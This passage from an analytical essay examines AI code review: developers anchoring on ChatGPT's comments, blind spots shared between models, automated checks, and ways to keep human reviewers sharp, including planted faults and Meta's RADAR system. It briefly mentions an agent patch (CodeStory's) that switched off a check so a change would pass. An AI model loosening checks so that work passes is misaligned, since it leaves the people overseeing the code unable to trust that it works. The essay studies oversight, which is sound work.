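The combined figure of 82.1% assumes that people would keep finding everything they found before they used AI. An experiment that Yang and colleagues cite gives reason to doubt this. In *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (2024), Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues had 29 developers, with an average of 11 years' programming experience, review 12 small programs containing 48 planted problems, including duplicated code, misleading documentation and faulty logic.

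The developers reviewed some programs unaided and others with a review that ChatGPT, running GPT-4, had already written. For a third set, the researchers gave them a review that listed every planted problem and told them it was automatically generated. The developers could keep, change or delete any comments and add their own.

The typical developer found half of the planted problems, with or without ChatGPT's review. ChatGPT alone found 42%. If the developer and ChatGPT had searched independently, they would together have found about 71%. But developers who started from ChatGPT's review kept 89% of its findings and added hardly any of the planted problems it had missed. They looked mainly where the AI had pointed, commenting on 371 different lines of code in total, compared with 484 for unaided developers.

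The reviews that started from ChatGPT's reported more problems, 11.8 on average compared with 7.7, but two other experienced developers rated the additional ones as less serious than those the researchers had planted. For example, ChatGPT missed a function that was supposed to convert numbers to base 16 but used base 8, and instead suggested adding comments to code that was already clear. Neither ChatGPT's review nor even a perfect one saved time, because developers still had to read each comment and check it against the code.

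The experiment is old, and current AI reviewers would presumably find more of the planted problems. The developers were also new to the programs, which had at most 528 lines, so they couldn't use the knowledge of a codebase that makes reviewers valuable. But better AI would not necessarily restore people's independent contribution. When developers received the perfect review, their final reviews usually included every planted problem because the AI's list did. A company with such a tool would catch most problems but might learn nothing about what its engineers could still find on their own.

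Tufano and colleagues suggest showing the AI's comments only after the human reviewer has submitted their own. That would keep the two searches separate, but the reviewer would do as much work as before, so it wouldn't shorten the queue.

AI review doesn't seem to have shortened the queue of changes waiting for review so far. In Newman and colleagues' survey, 78% of those who had used AI for review thought it had improved the quality of their reviews, and 68% thought it had made them faster. Yet people who used it more, or saw more AI comments, didn't report less difficulty keeping up with the volume of changes. Those who had used it at all reported slightly more difficulty than those who hadn't, perhaps because overloaded reviewers are the most likely to try it.

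### Shared blind spots

A second check adds most when it misses different defects from the first. Suppose that each of two reviewers misses 30% of defects. If their mistakes are unrelated, only 9% of defects will get past both. If they always miss the same defects, 30% will get past both, and the second review will catch nothing new. The errors left in an agent's code are ones the agent failed to detect, and a reviewer built on the same model may miss them too.

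CRBugBench can't show how serious this is, because its changes go back to 2015 and people wrote the early ones. The 71.9% may therefore overstate how well an AI reviewer would do on code from a closely related model. GitHub's records can't settle the question either, because they rarely show which model is behind a product. *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests* (2026) points this out and proposes planting bugs in realistic changes, then comparing reviewers that use the same model as the code's author, a related model or an unrelated one.

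The small experiments that come closest to testing this suggest that AI reviewers' blind spots depend on the kind of error. Zietsman (2026), in *The Specification as Quality Gate*, planted one bug in each of several short functions and had AI models review every function five times. Claude caught every textbook error, such as a loop that stops one step early, in all five reviews. The models struggled when the code broke a professional convention that it didn't mention. One function calculated an aircraft's reserve fuel with the requirements for jet and piston aircraft swapped. Claude and OpenAI's Codex missed this in all five reviews, and Claude confidently gave the swapped figures as the real rule. Google's Gemini caught it every time. All the models, including Amazon's, missed a violation of a rule about which medical codes can serve as a patient's main diagnosis.

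A model from another company can therefore help if it has learned the missing fact. It can't help with facts that no model has learned, which usually include a company's private business rules. Zietsman's experiments are too small to show how often such errors occur, and he chose many of the bugs because he expected AI to miss them.

Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, made the same comparison on a larger scale, with 150 errors planted in 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts that Claude Opus 4.6 had apparently written. Two fresh reviews by Opus 4.6 together found 42.7% of the errors, while one review by Opus 4.6 and one by OpenAI's GPT-5.4 together found 56.7%. Two reviews by GPT-5.4 did not do significantly worse than the mixed pair, so the improvement may have come from GPT-5.4 being a better reviewer rather than from using two different models. Song also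 discarded one run with unreliable records and could not fully verify the other same-model records.

Other results also suggest that a reviewer's ability matters more than whether it is a different model from the one that wrote the code. In *Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 each wrote solutions to 116 programming puzzles. A reviewing model then read each solution, without running it, and either kept or rewrote it.

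| Author | Reviewer | Solved before review | Solved after review | Programs fixed | Programs broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 71.6% | 89.7% | 26 | 5 |
| GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5 | 71.6% | 84.5% | 21 | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.4% | 91.4% | 3 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 | 91.4% | 82.8% | 3 | 13 |

GPT-5.5 improved a lot when it checked its own work, so having a model review itself can help. But when it reviewed a stronger model's solutions, it broke 13 correct programs and fixed only 3. False alarms do the most damage in this situation, where the reviewer acts on them and nobody checks its changes. The programs solved puzzles with complete written descriptions, which are an easy case for AI, so these results are weak evidence about errors that come from missing business knowledge.

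Yang and colleagues likewise found no advantage in using different models. Pooling three reviews by different models caught slightly fewer bugs than pooling three by GPT-5.6 Sol alone. A company that buys a second vendor's tool only for independent review may not gain much independence. Song also cites a study by Kim and colleagues, which found that larger and more accurate models make more similar mistakes. If that continues, better AI reviewers will miss fewer defects, but a growing share of those will be defects that every AI misses.

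### What automated checks can catch

Besides tests, software teams use other checks that don't need a model's judgment, including type checking, formal proof and staged release. Type checking confirms, without running the code, that each operation receives the right kind of value, such as numbers rather than text for a function that does addition. In a formal proof, a program verifies a mathematical argument that the code meets a precise written specification for every input the specification covers. In a staged release, a company gives a change to a small share of users and watches for errors before giving it to the rest.

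| Check | Good at catching | Usually misses | Would it stop the SymPy patch? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests | Known cases that stop working | Cases nobody thought to test, and wrong expected results | Only if a test tries an imaginary coordinate in unevaluated mode |
| Type checking | Mismatched or missing values | Code that handles the right kind of value wrongly | No, because switching off a check creates no mismatch |
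| Formal proof | Any violation of the specification | Anything the specification omits or gets wrong | Yes, if the specification forbids imaginary coordinates in every mode |
| Staged release | Crashes, slowdowns and errors that show up quickly | Silent wrong answers, rare conditions and poor structure | Probably not, because the patch accepts bad points without any error |

Tests are the most familiar of these checks, and agents have made them easy to write. But a test that an agent derives from its own code may contain the same misunderstanding as the code. Zietsman proposes writing the tests first, as plain scenarios that a program can run. For example, if a list has 10 items and each page holds 5, the second page must show items 6 to 10. His scenarios caught every planted bug, including the ones that all the models missed. This is weak evidence, since he knew where the bugs were when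 he wrote the scenarios, but it does show that a written rule can catch errors a second model can't. Once somebody has recorded the medical coding rule, a test will enforce it even if every AI reviewer would miss the violation.

Type checking catches far fewer kinds of error than testing, but it applies to every line it can analyse and doesn't depend on anyone choosing good examples. A strict checker might have flagged the original SymPy code, which used a mathematical expression where a true-or-false value belonged. But it can't detect that a geometry library shouldn't accept imaginary points.

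A formal proof removes the main weakness of testing because it covers every input. But proofs take a lot of work and are best suited to small components with stable, exact requirements, such as encryption. Every change to the code may require a new proof, although AI could make proofs much easier to write. Even then, a proof wouldn't catch a mistaken requirement. If the specification for an airline's software contains the swapped fuel reserves, the proof will only confirm that the software uses them.

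Staged release is the only one of the four that tries the software on real users under real conditions, so it can reveal problems that nobody predicted. But somebody has to notice a problem while the group is still small. Suppose a fault affects one user in 100,000 each day and the company first releases the change to 10,000 people. It would expect one report every ten days. If it waits only two days before releasing to a million users, it will probably see no failures in the first group and then about ten a day after the wider release. A slow release also does little about a bug like Microsoft's, which stayed hidden for months.

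Together, these checks could stop a large share of ordinary bugs before a person has to look for them. All of them except staged release compare the code with something a person or an AI has already decided, and can't show whether that decision was right.

### Does anyone still need to read the code?

Some companies have stopped requiring people to read code. Newman and colleagues describe software "factories" at OpenAI and the security company StrongDM, where agents do nearly all the work. StrongDM's instructions to its agents include the rule "Code must not be reviewed by humans." *The End of Code Review* makes a similar case in principle, and some practitioners in Agarwal and colleagues' sample argue that an agent can check its own work as it goes.

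The case for replacing the human check is stronger than it was a year ago. AI reviewers now find many of the bugs that people miss, cost a few dollars, and don't get tired during a long queue. As agents and AI reviewers improve, a person who reads every line will find fewer faults, and people are bad at spotting rare ones. Making engineers reread code that has passed several automated checks may waste the time of the people whose judgment is scarcest.

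Others require human review of every change. According to Newman and colleagues, these include the guidelines of OWASP, a non-profit that publishes advice on software security, and Debian, a volunteer project that produces a widely used operating system. Their reasons are security and the need for a person to be responsible. Responsibility matters even if the person catches few bugs, because an AI reviewer can't answer to customers for a failure. But someone who signs off on a change without understanding it only appears to take responsibility.

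The two sides often mean different things by review. One meaning is reading every line to find a faulty condition, which is the part AI is taking over fastest. The other is deciding whether the change should exist, whether it belongs in this part of the system and whether the specification describes what users need. Yang and colleagues found that people's odds of catching maintainability problems were 2.7 times those of AI reviewers, while AI did better on severe bugs. The AI was instructed to concentrate on important findings, which may explain part of the difference, so a different prompt could narrow the gap.

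Developers already seem to be moving towards this division of work. In Newman and colleagues' survey, 71% agreed that their reviewing had shifted towards higher-level concerns such as design and intent, and more than half said they now spend more effort checking that a change solves the right problem. More respondents agreed than disagreed that authors discuss designs with them less in advance than they used to, since an agent can build a design as quickly as people can debate it. Where that happens, code review is the first time anyone else sees the design, so a company that abolished code review would lose its design review as well.

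A team could hold the design review before the agent starts, as the critics of code review recommend. This works if people can write down in advance everything that matters. Castle and Rubeck's trial suggests they can't yet, because the recorded rules only partly covered new cases. Design reviews at the company Mäntylä and Lassenius studied also missed some design problems. Such problems may be visible only once the code exists, although a reviewer could look for them in the structure of a change without checking each line.

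People who judge designs also need to know the system, and many learn it by reading changes. One person Newman and colleagues interviewed had built his own review agent but was reluctant to let it run unattended because review was "my main mechanism for understanding what's happening in the product". An engineer who only approves specifications may gradually lose the knowledge of the code needed to see that a specification doesn't fit it. Nobody has tested how long that would take, or whether an AI's explanations of the code would prevent it.

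Yang and colleagues conclude that companies can do without human reviewers only for narrow changes with minor consequences, and that a person should make the final decision on anything important. This limit will move as the models improve, and they advise companies to find it by testing AI reviewers on bugs from their own history. Somebody still has to decide which changes are minor. CodeStory's patch was a small repair to an obscure error in a passing test suite, and a company sorting its changes by apparent risk might well have accepted it without human review.

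## What could keep engineers' judgment sharp?

Even if AI reviewers take over most of the checking, companies will need people who can judge the changes that matter most. In a survey by Jahan and colleagues, 89.8% of professionals said they always or often verify AI-written code, more often by reading it than by running automated tests. The survey didn't measure whether this verification worked, and aviation research suggests that telling people to be careful does little. Which remedy helps depends on why a reviewer misses defects.

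### Practice and explanation

The simplest remedy for lost skill is to do some work without AI. Cassidy Williams, a senior director at the code-hosting company GitHub, told IT Brew that developers who want to keep their manual skills can still open an editor and write code. Half a day of this a week would take up about 10% of a team's working time. Rules that require pilots to have made recent landings are based on the same idea, but no published trial seems to have tested whether regular unaided work makes engineers better reviewers.

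The kind of practice probably matters. Airline pilots kept most of their hand-flying skill but struggled to navigate and to diagnose broken instruments. In Anthropic's trial, beginners who used AI fell furthest behind in debugging. An engineer with half a day to spare should probably spend it tracking down a bug rather than typing routine code.

Another option is to write only the riskiest parts by hand. One practitioner quoted by Agarwal and colleagues would have a person write any code that touches security, logins or core data structures, and have a lead engineer review it. Some experimental evidence supports this. In *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development*, Oertel, Klünder and Hebig (2026) had 35 students, academics and professional developers write one small Java method by hand and another with an AI chatbot. The researchers then planted four faults in each method,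 such as a count that was off by one, and asked participants to find them, along with five faults in a method they had never seen.

| Code | Planted faults found | Average time spent searching |
|---|---|---|
| Written by hand | 88.5% | 2 min 3 s |
| Produced with the chatbot | 80% | 2 min 33 s |
| Never seen before | 66.9% | 4 min 8 s |

Writing by hand took about ten minutes longer (24 minutes 41 seconds on average, against 14 minutes 31 seconds). That is a lot of extra time to catch a few more faults in a routine method, but it may be worthwhile for code that handles payments. Part of the advantage came from memory. Participants said they had simply remembered the original code for 59% of the faults they found in their own methods, compared with 34% in the chatbot's. The test came soon after the writing, so the advantage may shrink over the following months. Only the person who wrote the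 code has this advantage, because a colleague who reviews the change sees the code as a newcomer would. A team would gain most by asking whoever wrote a risky part to review later changes to it.

A less demanding compromise is to let AI help while a person still writes the code. In *(Im)Paired Programming* (Balepur, Baumler and colleagues, 2026), 54 computer science students built a small web game. Half used an agent that edited their code, and the others used a chatbot that gave only generic snippets of up to five lines. The agent's users worked faster and more accurately but understood their own code much less well. Those who accepted its edits automatically tended to understand least, though less able students may also have been more likely to accept edits that way. Students still preferred the agent, so a team that let its engineers choose would probably end up using agents.

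Engineers can also explain a change aloud before anyone approves it. Ed Frederici of Appfire calls this an "oral defense" of the decision to accept what the AI produced. *Cognitive Debt in the GenAI Era* (Tavantzis, Trinkenreich and colleagues, 2026), a review of 76 practitioner sources, found similar proposals for "comprehension gates", which block a change until somebody shows that they understand it. *From Technical Debt to Cognitive and Intent Debt* (2026) suggests walkthroughs in which developers explain code they did not write. These proposals address comprehension debt more directly than they address general skill.

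A fifteen-minute explanation takes half an hour of working time because two people attend. The obvious weakness is that an engineer can recite the agent's own summary. Balepur and colleagues' results may help in choosing what to ask. Their agent users did worse when asked what a piece of their code was for, but not when asked what would happen if it changed. Nobody appears to have tested whether such explanations reduce escaped defects.

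### Keeping reviewers alert

Yu and colleagues suggest three remedies for reviewers who have become too trusting, but they tested none of them. Teams could rotate reviewers so that nobody handles too many of the agents' changes, have a second person inspect long runs of approvals, and show reviewers how their approval rate has changed alongside the defects that later appeared.

Auditing runs of approvals takes little effort, but the run length that triggers an audit has to depend on how often the reviewer normally approves changes. Someone who normally approves nine changes in ten will approve ten in a row about 35% of the time by chance. For someone who approves four in ten, the chance is about one in 10,000. A single threshold for everyone would mostly flag people who review easy changes. The audit also has to include rereading the code, since a long run may only mean that the agent did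 good work.

Forcing people to slow down seems unlikely to help. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* cites an experiment in which making people wait before they answered did not stop them from missing rare targets. Requiring reviewers to keep a change open for ten minutes could fail in the same way.

Planting known faults has a better record, and most of the evidence comes from airports. Many countries require threat image projection, in which a system adds an X-ray image of a weapon or bomb to the image of a passenger's bag. If the screener flags it, the system immediately reveals that the threat was fake. Managers track each screener's results, and screeners whose monthly score falls below a set standard must retrain. Research found that detection rose in airports that adopted the system compared with airports that had not. Outsiders can't check how well it works now,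 because the performance data are classified.

Laboratory experiments support the idea, within limits. In the last of four experiments in the probe-trials study, 81 people searched arrays of letters for two targets that rarely appeared. Mixing in extra arrays that always contained a target raised the share of real targets people found from 68.7% to 74.4%. Detection of the target that appeared more often in the extra arrays rose from 70.5% to 78.9%, which accounted for about three-quarters of the gain. Detection of the other rose by three points, which could be chance. Telling people whether they had found the targets in the extra arrays helped, especially with the target they saw less often.

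If code review works the same way, a team that plants wrong conditions will get better at spotting them but may still overlook a missing security check. The planted faults should resemble the ones the team most fears, and the best source is the team's own defects that reached production. They also have to look real. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, warn that projected images sometimes contain visible artifacts or show implausible situations, which could make the system less effective. An unfamiliar coding style would also reveal that a fault was planted.

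In those experiments, one array in six was an extra one, and few software teams would accept a sixth of their reviews being fake. Planted faults also need an automatic block, so that any that reviewers approve can't reach users. Several experiments have used planted faults to measure what reviewers find in a single session, but there seems to be no published trial of planting them in everyday code review.

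### Giving reviewers less to read

Making changes smaller is the remedy for overload with the most direct evidence. In the experiment by Baum, Schneider and Bacchelli, reviewers found a larger share of the defects in a small change than in larger ones. Practitioners in Tavantzis and colleagues' review also recommend "review-sized changes", and seven of Oertel and colleagues' participants said they ask the AI for smaller portions of code. But splitting a change doesn't reduce the total amount of code, and a reviewer who sees it in pieces may not notice that the overall design is poor.

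Limiting how much each person reviews protects their attention only if something also limits the number of changes coming in. Otherwise, the changes wait in a queue. A team can stop starting new agent tasks when the queue reaches a certain length. Meta already caps how many changes some of its automated tools can merge each day without human review. With such a limit, a team produces less code than its agents could write.

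Adding an AI reviewer may not reduce the load either. *Does the AI Reviewer Alleviate or Aggravate the Maintenance Burden?* (2026) found that after projects adopted GitHub's Copilot reviewer, maintainers reviewed about 10% more pull requests, with about 14% more comments on each. Together, those increases would mean about 25% more comments.

The most used remedy is to reserve human review for risky changes. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) describes RADAR, a system that decides which changes can merge without human review. It excludes some code outright, including code covered by financial-reporting law. A machine-learning model then scores how likely each remaining change is to cause an incident. By default, only the safest 5% of human-written changes qualify, compared with the safest half of changes from automated tools with a good record. A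 good record requires 60 days without causing an incident. An AI reviewer then reads most of the qualifying changes and approves a change only if it is at least 8 out of 10 confident and finds no sign of risk. Everything else goes to a human.

RADAR had reviewed 535,290 changes and merged 331,720 of them. The merged changes had a third the revert rate of other changes and one-fiftieth the incident rate. These ratios are less impressive than they look because RADAR picks the changes least likely to fail. Meta gives the example of a risk score that flags 10% of changes and catches 60% of those that would cause an incident. If 10 of every 1,000 changes would cause an incident, the 100 flagged changes would contain 6 of them and the other 900 would contain 4. Even before review, a flagged change would then be about 14 times as likely to cause an incident as an unflagged one.

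The results therefore show that Meta can identify safe changes, but not what human reviewers would have caught in them. Meta's experts examined the incidents and seem to have concluded that human review would not have caught any. A stronger test would still send a random tenth of the qualifying changes to human reviewers and count the defects they found. Adams and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison was not randomized. They also report that the median time to close a change fell by "over 330%", which is impossible and presumably means that human-reviewed changes took several times as long.

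### Where the remedies conflict

Sorting changes by risk helps engineers notice the dangerous ones but gives them less practice reading code. In the invented example, 10 of the 1,000 changes are dangerous, or one in every 100. Among the flagged changes, about one in 17 is dangerous, and the research on rare targets suggests that people who read only those would miss a smaller share of the dangerous changes they read. But they would read only a tenth as much code. Engineers learn where things are in a codebase partly by reading dull changes to it, and the best evidence on what makes reviewers effective is about knowledge of the code. Adams and colleagues think the trade-off currently favours automation at Meta, because the changes RADAR handles differ from those people usually review, but they expect this could change as RADAR handles more. Having people read a few randomly chosen low-risk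 changes would preserve some of the practice and test whether the sorting works.

Rotating reviewers has a similar drawback. A reviewer who is new to an agent's work may be more alert, but will understand less of the code if that is new to them too. Reviewers in open-source projects may already be working on less familiar code. Xu and Medappa found that core developers reviewed code across a wider range of repositories after Copilot arrived. Teams can limit this problem by rotating reviews among two or three people who all know the same part of the system.

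Requiring a senior engineer's approval, as Amazon reportedly did, adds work for the people whose judgment the rule relies on. Agarwal and colleagues' theory predicts that checking every change slows a team down, while checking only risky changes speeds it up. A senior approval rule is easier to sustain if it covers few changes and the company sets aside hours for it. Less experienced engineers could also sit in on the explanations, so that more people would be able to approve changes later.

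Working without AI conflicts mainly with output targets, like the one at the company that set out to double its pull requests per engineer. It also leaves colleagues with less to review, because an engineer who spends half a day debugging by hand submits fewer changes.

### An arrangement a team could copy

Consider a team of eight engineers, three of them senior, who submit 80 changes a week, about as many per person as at that company. The times below are guesses, and a team would replace them with its own.

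| Kind of change | Number a week | Before merging | Human time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low-risk | 40 | Tests and an AI reviewer check them all, and a person reads four chosen at random | 1 h 20 min |
| Ordinary | 32 | One of two or three people who know that part of the code reads the change for 20 minutes | 10 h 40 min |
| High-risk | 8 | The author explains the change to a senior engineer for 15 minutes, and the senior engineer then reads it for 45 | 10 h |
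| Planted faults | 2 | Reviewers treat them as ordinary changes, then learn the answer | 40 min |

This comes to less than 23 hours a week for the whole team, with each senior engineer reviewing for a little over four hours. Each engineer also spends half a day a week working without AI, on debugging or on the riskiest part of a high-risk change. That adds 32 hours, so the arrangement takes about a sixth of the team's time. Nobody reviews for more than an hour a day, and when changes have waited longer than two days, the team starts no new agent tasks until it has caught up. The team counts any change that removes or loosens a check as high-risk, so that a change like CodeStory's isn't treated as a small repair.

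Twice a year, everyone also reviews a batch of changes without AI, knowing that at least one is faulty. The team can then track the following:

| Warning sign | Likely cause | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers miss more planted faults in busy weeks than in quiet ones | Too much code | Start fewer agent tasks |
| Reviewers miss planted faults in everyday review but find similar ones in the half-yearly batch | Reduced attention | Plant more faults and change who reviews what |
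| Engineers find fewer faults in the half-yearly batch than before | Lost skill | Spend more time debugging without AI |
| Nobody can explain what a recently changed file is for | Comprehension debt | Hold a walkthrough, or rewrite the file by hand |
| A serious fault turns up among the randomly chosen low-risk changes | Poor sorting | Tighten the definition of low risk |

A single team would collect these measurements slowly. Two planted faults a week make 52 in six months, and if reviewers caught 60% of them, their true catch rate could be anywhere from about 47% to 73%. The team would notice a collapse but not a gradual decline. Ten teams pooling their results could detect a fall of about ten points between one half-year and the next. The random sample of low-risk changes is more informative. If people read 104 of these changes in six months and found no serious faults, the true rate of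 serious faults would probably be below 3%, assuming the readers recognised the faults they saw. Two planted faults a week are far fewer than in the laboratory experiments, so they might measure reviewers' attention without improving it.

A company with ten such teams could also test the arrangement by randomly choosing five to start immediately and five to start six months later. All ten would receive planted faults from the beginning, so that the company could compare the two groups' catch rates as well as their escaped defects. Without the later group, almost any arrangement could look successful, because better agents could reduce escaped defects over those six months.
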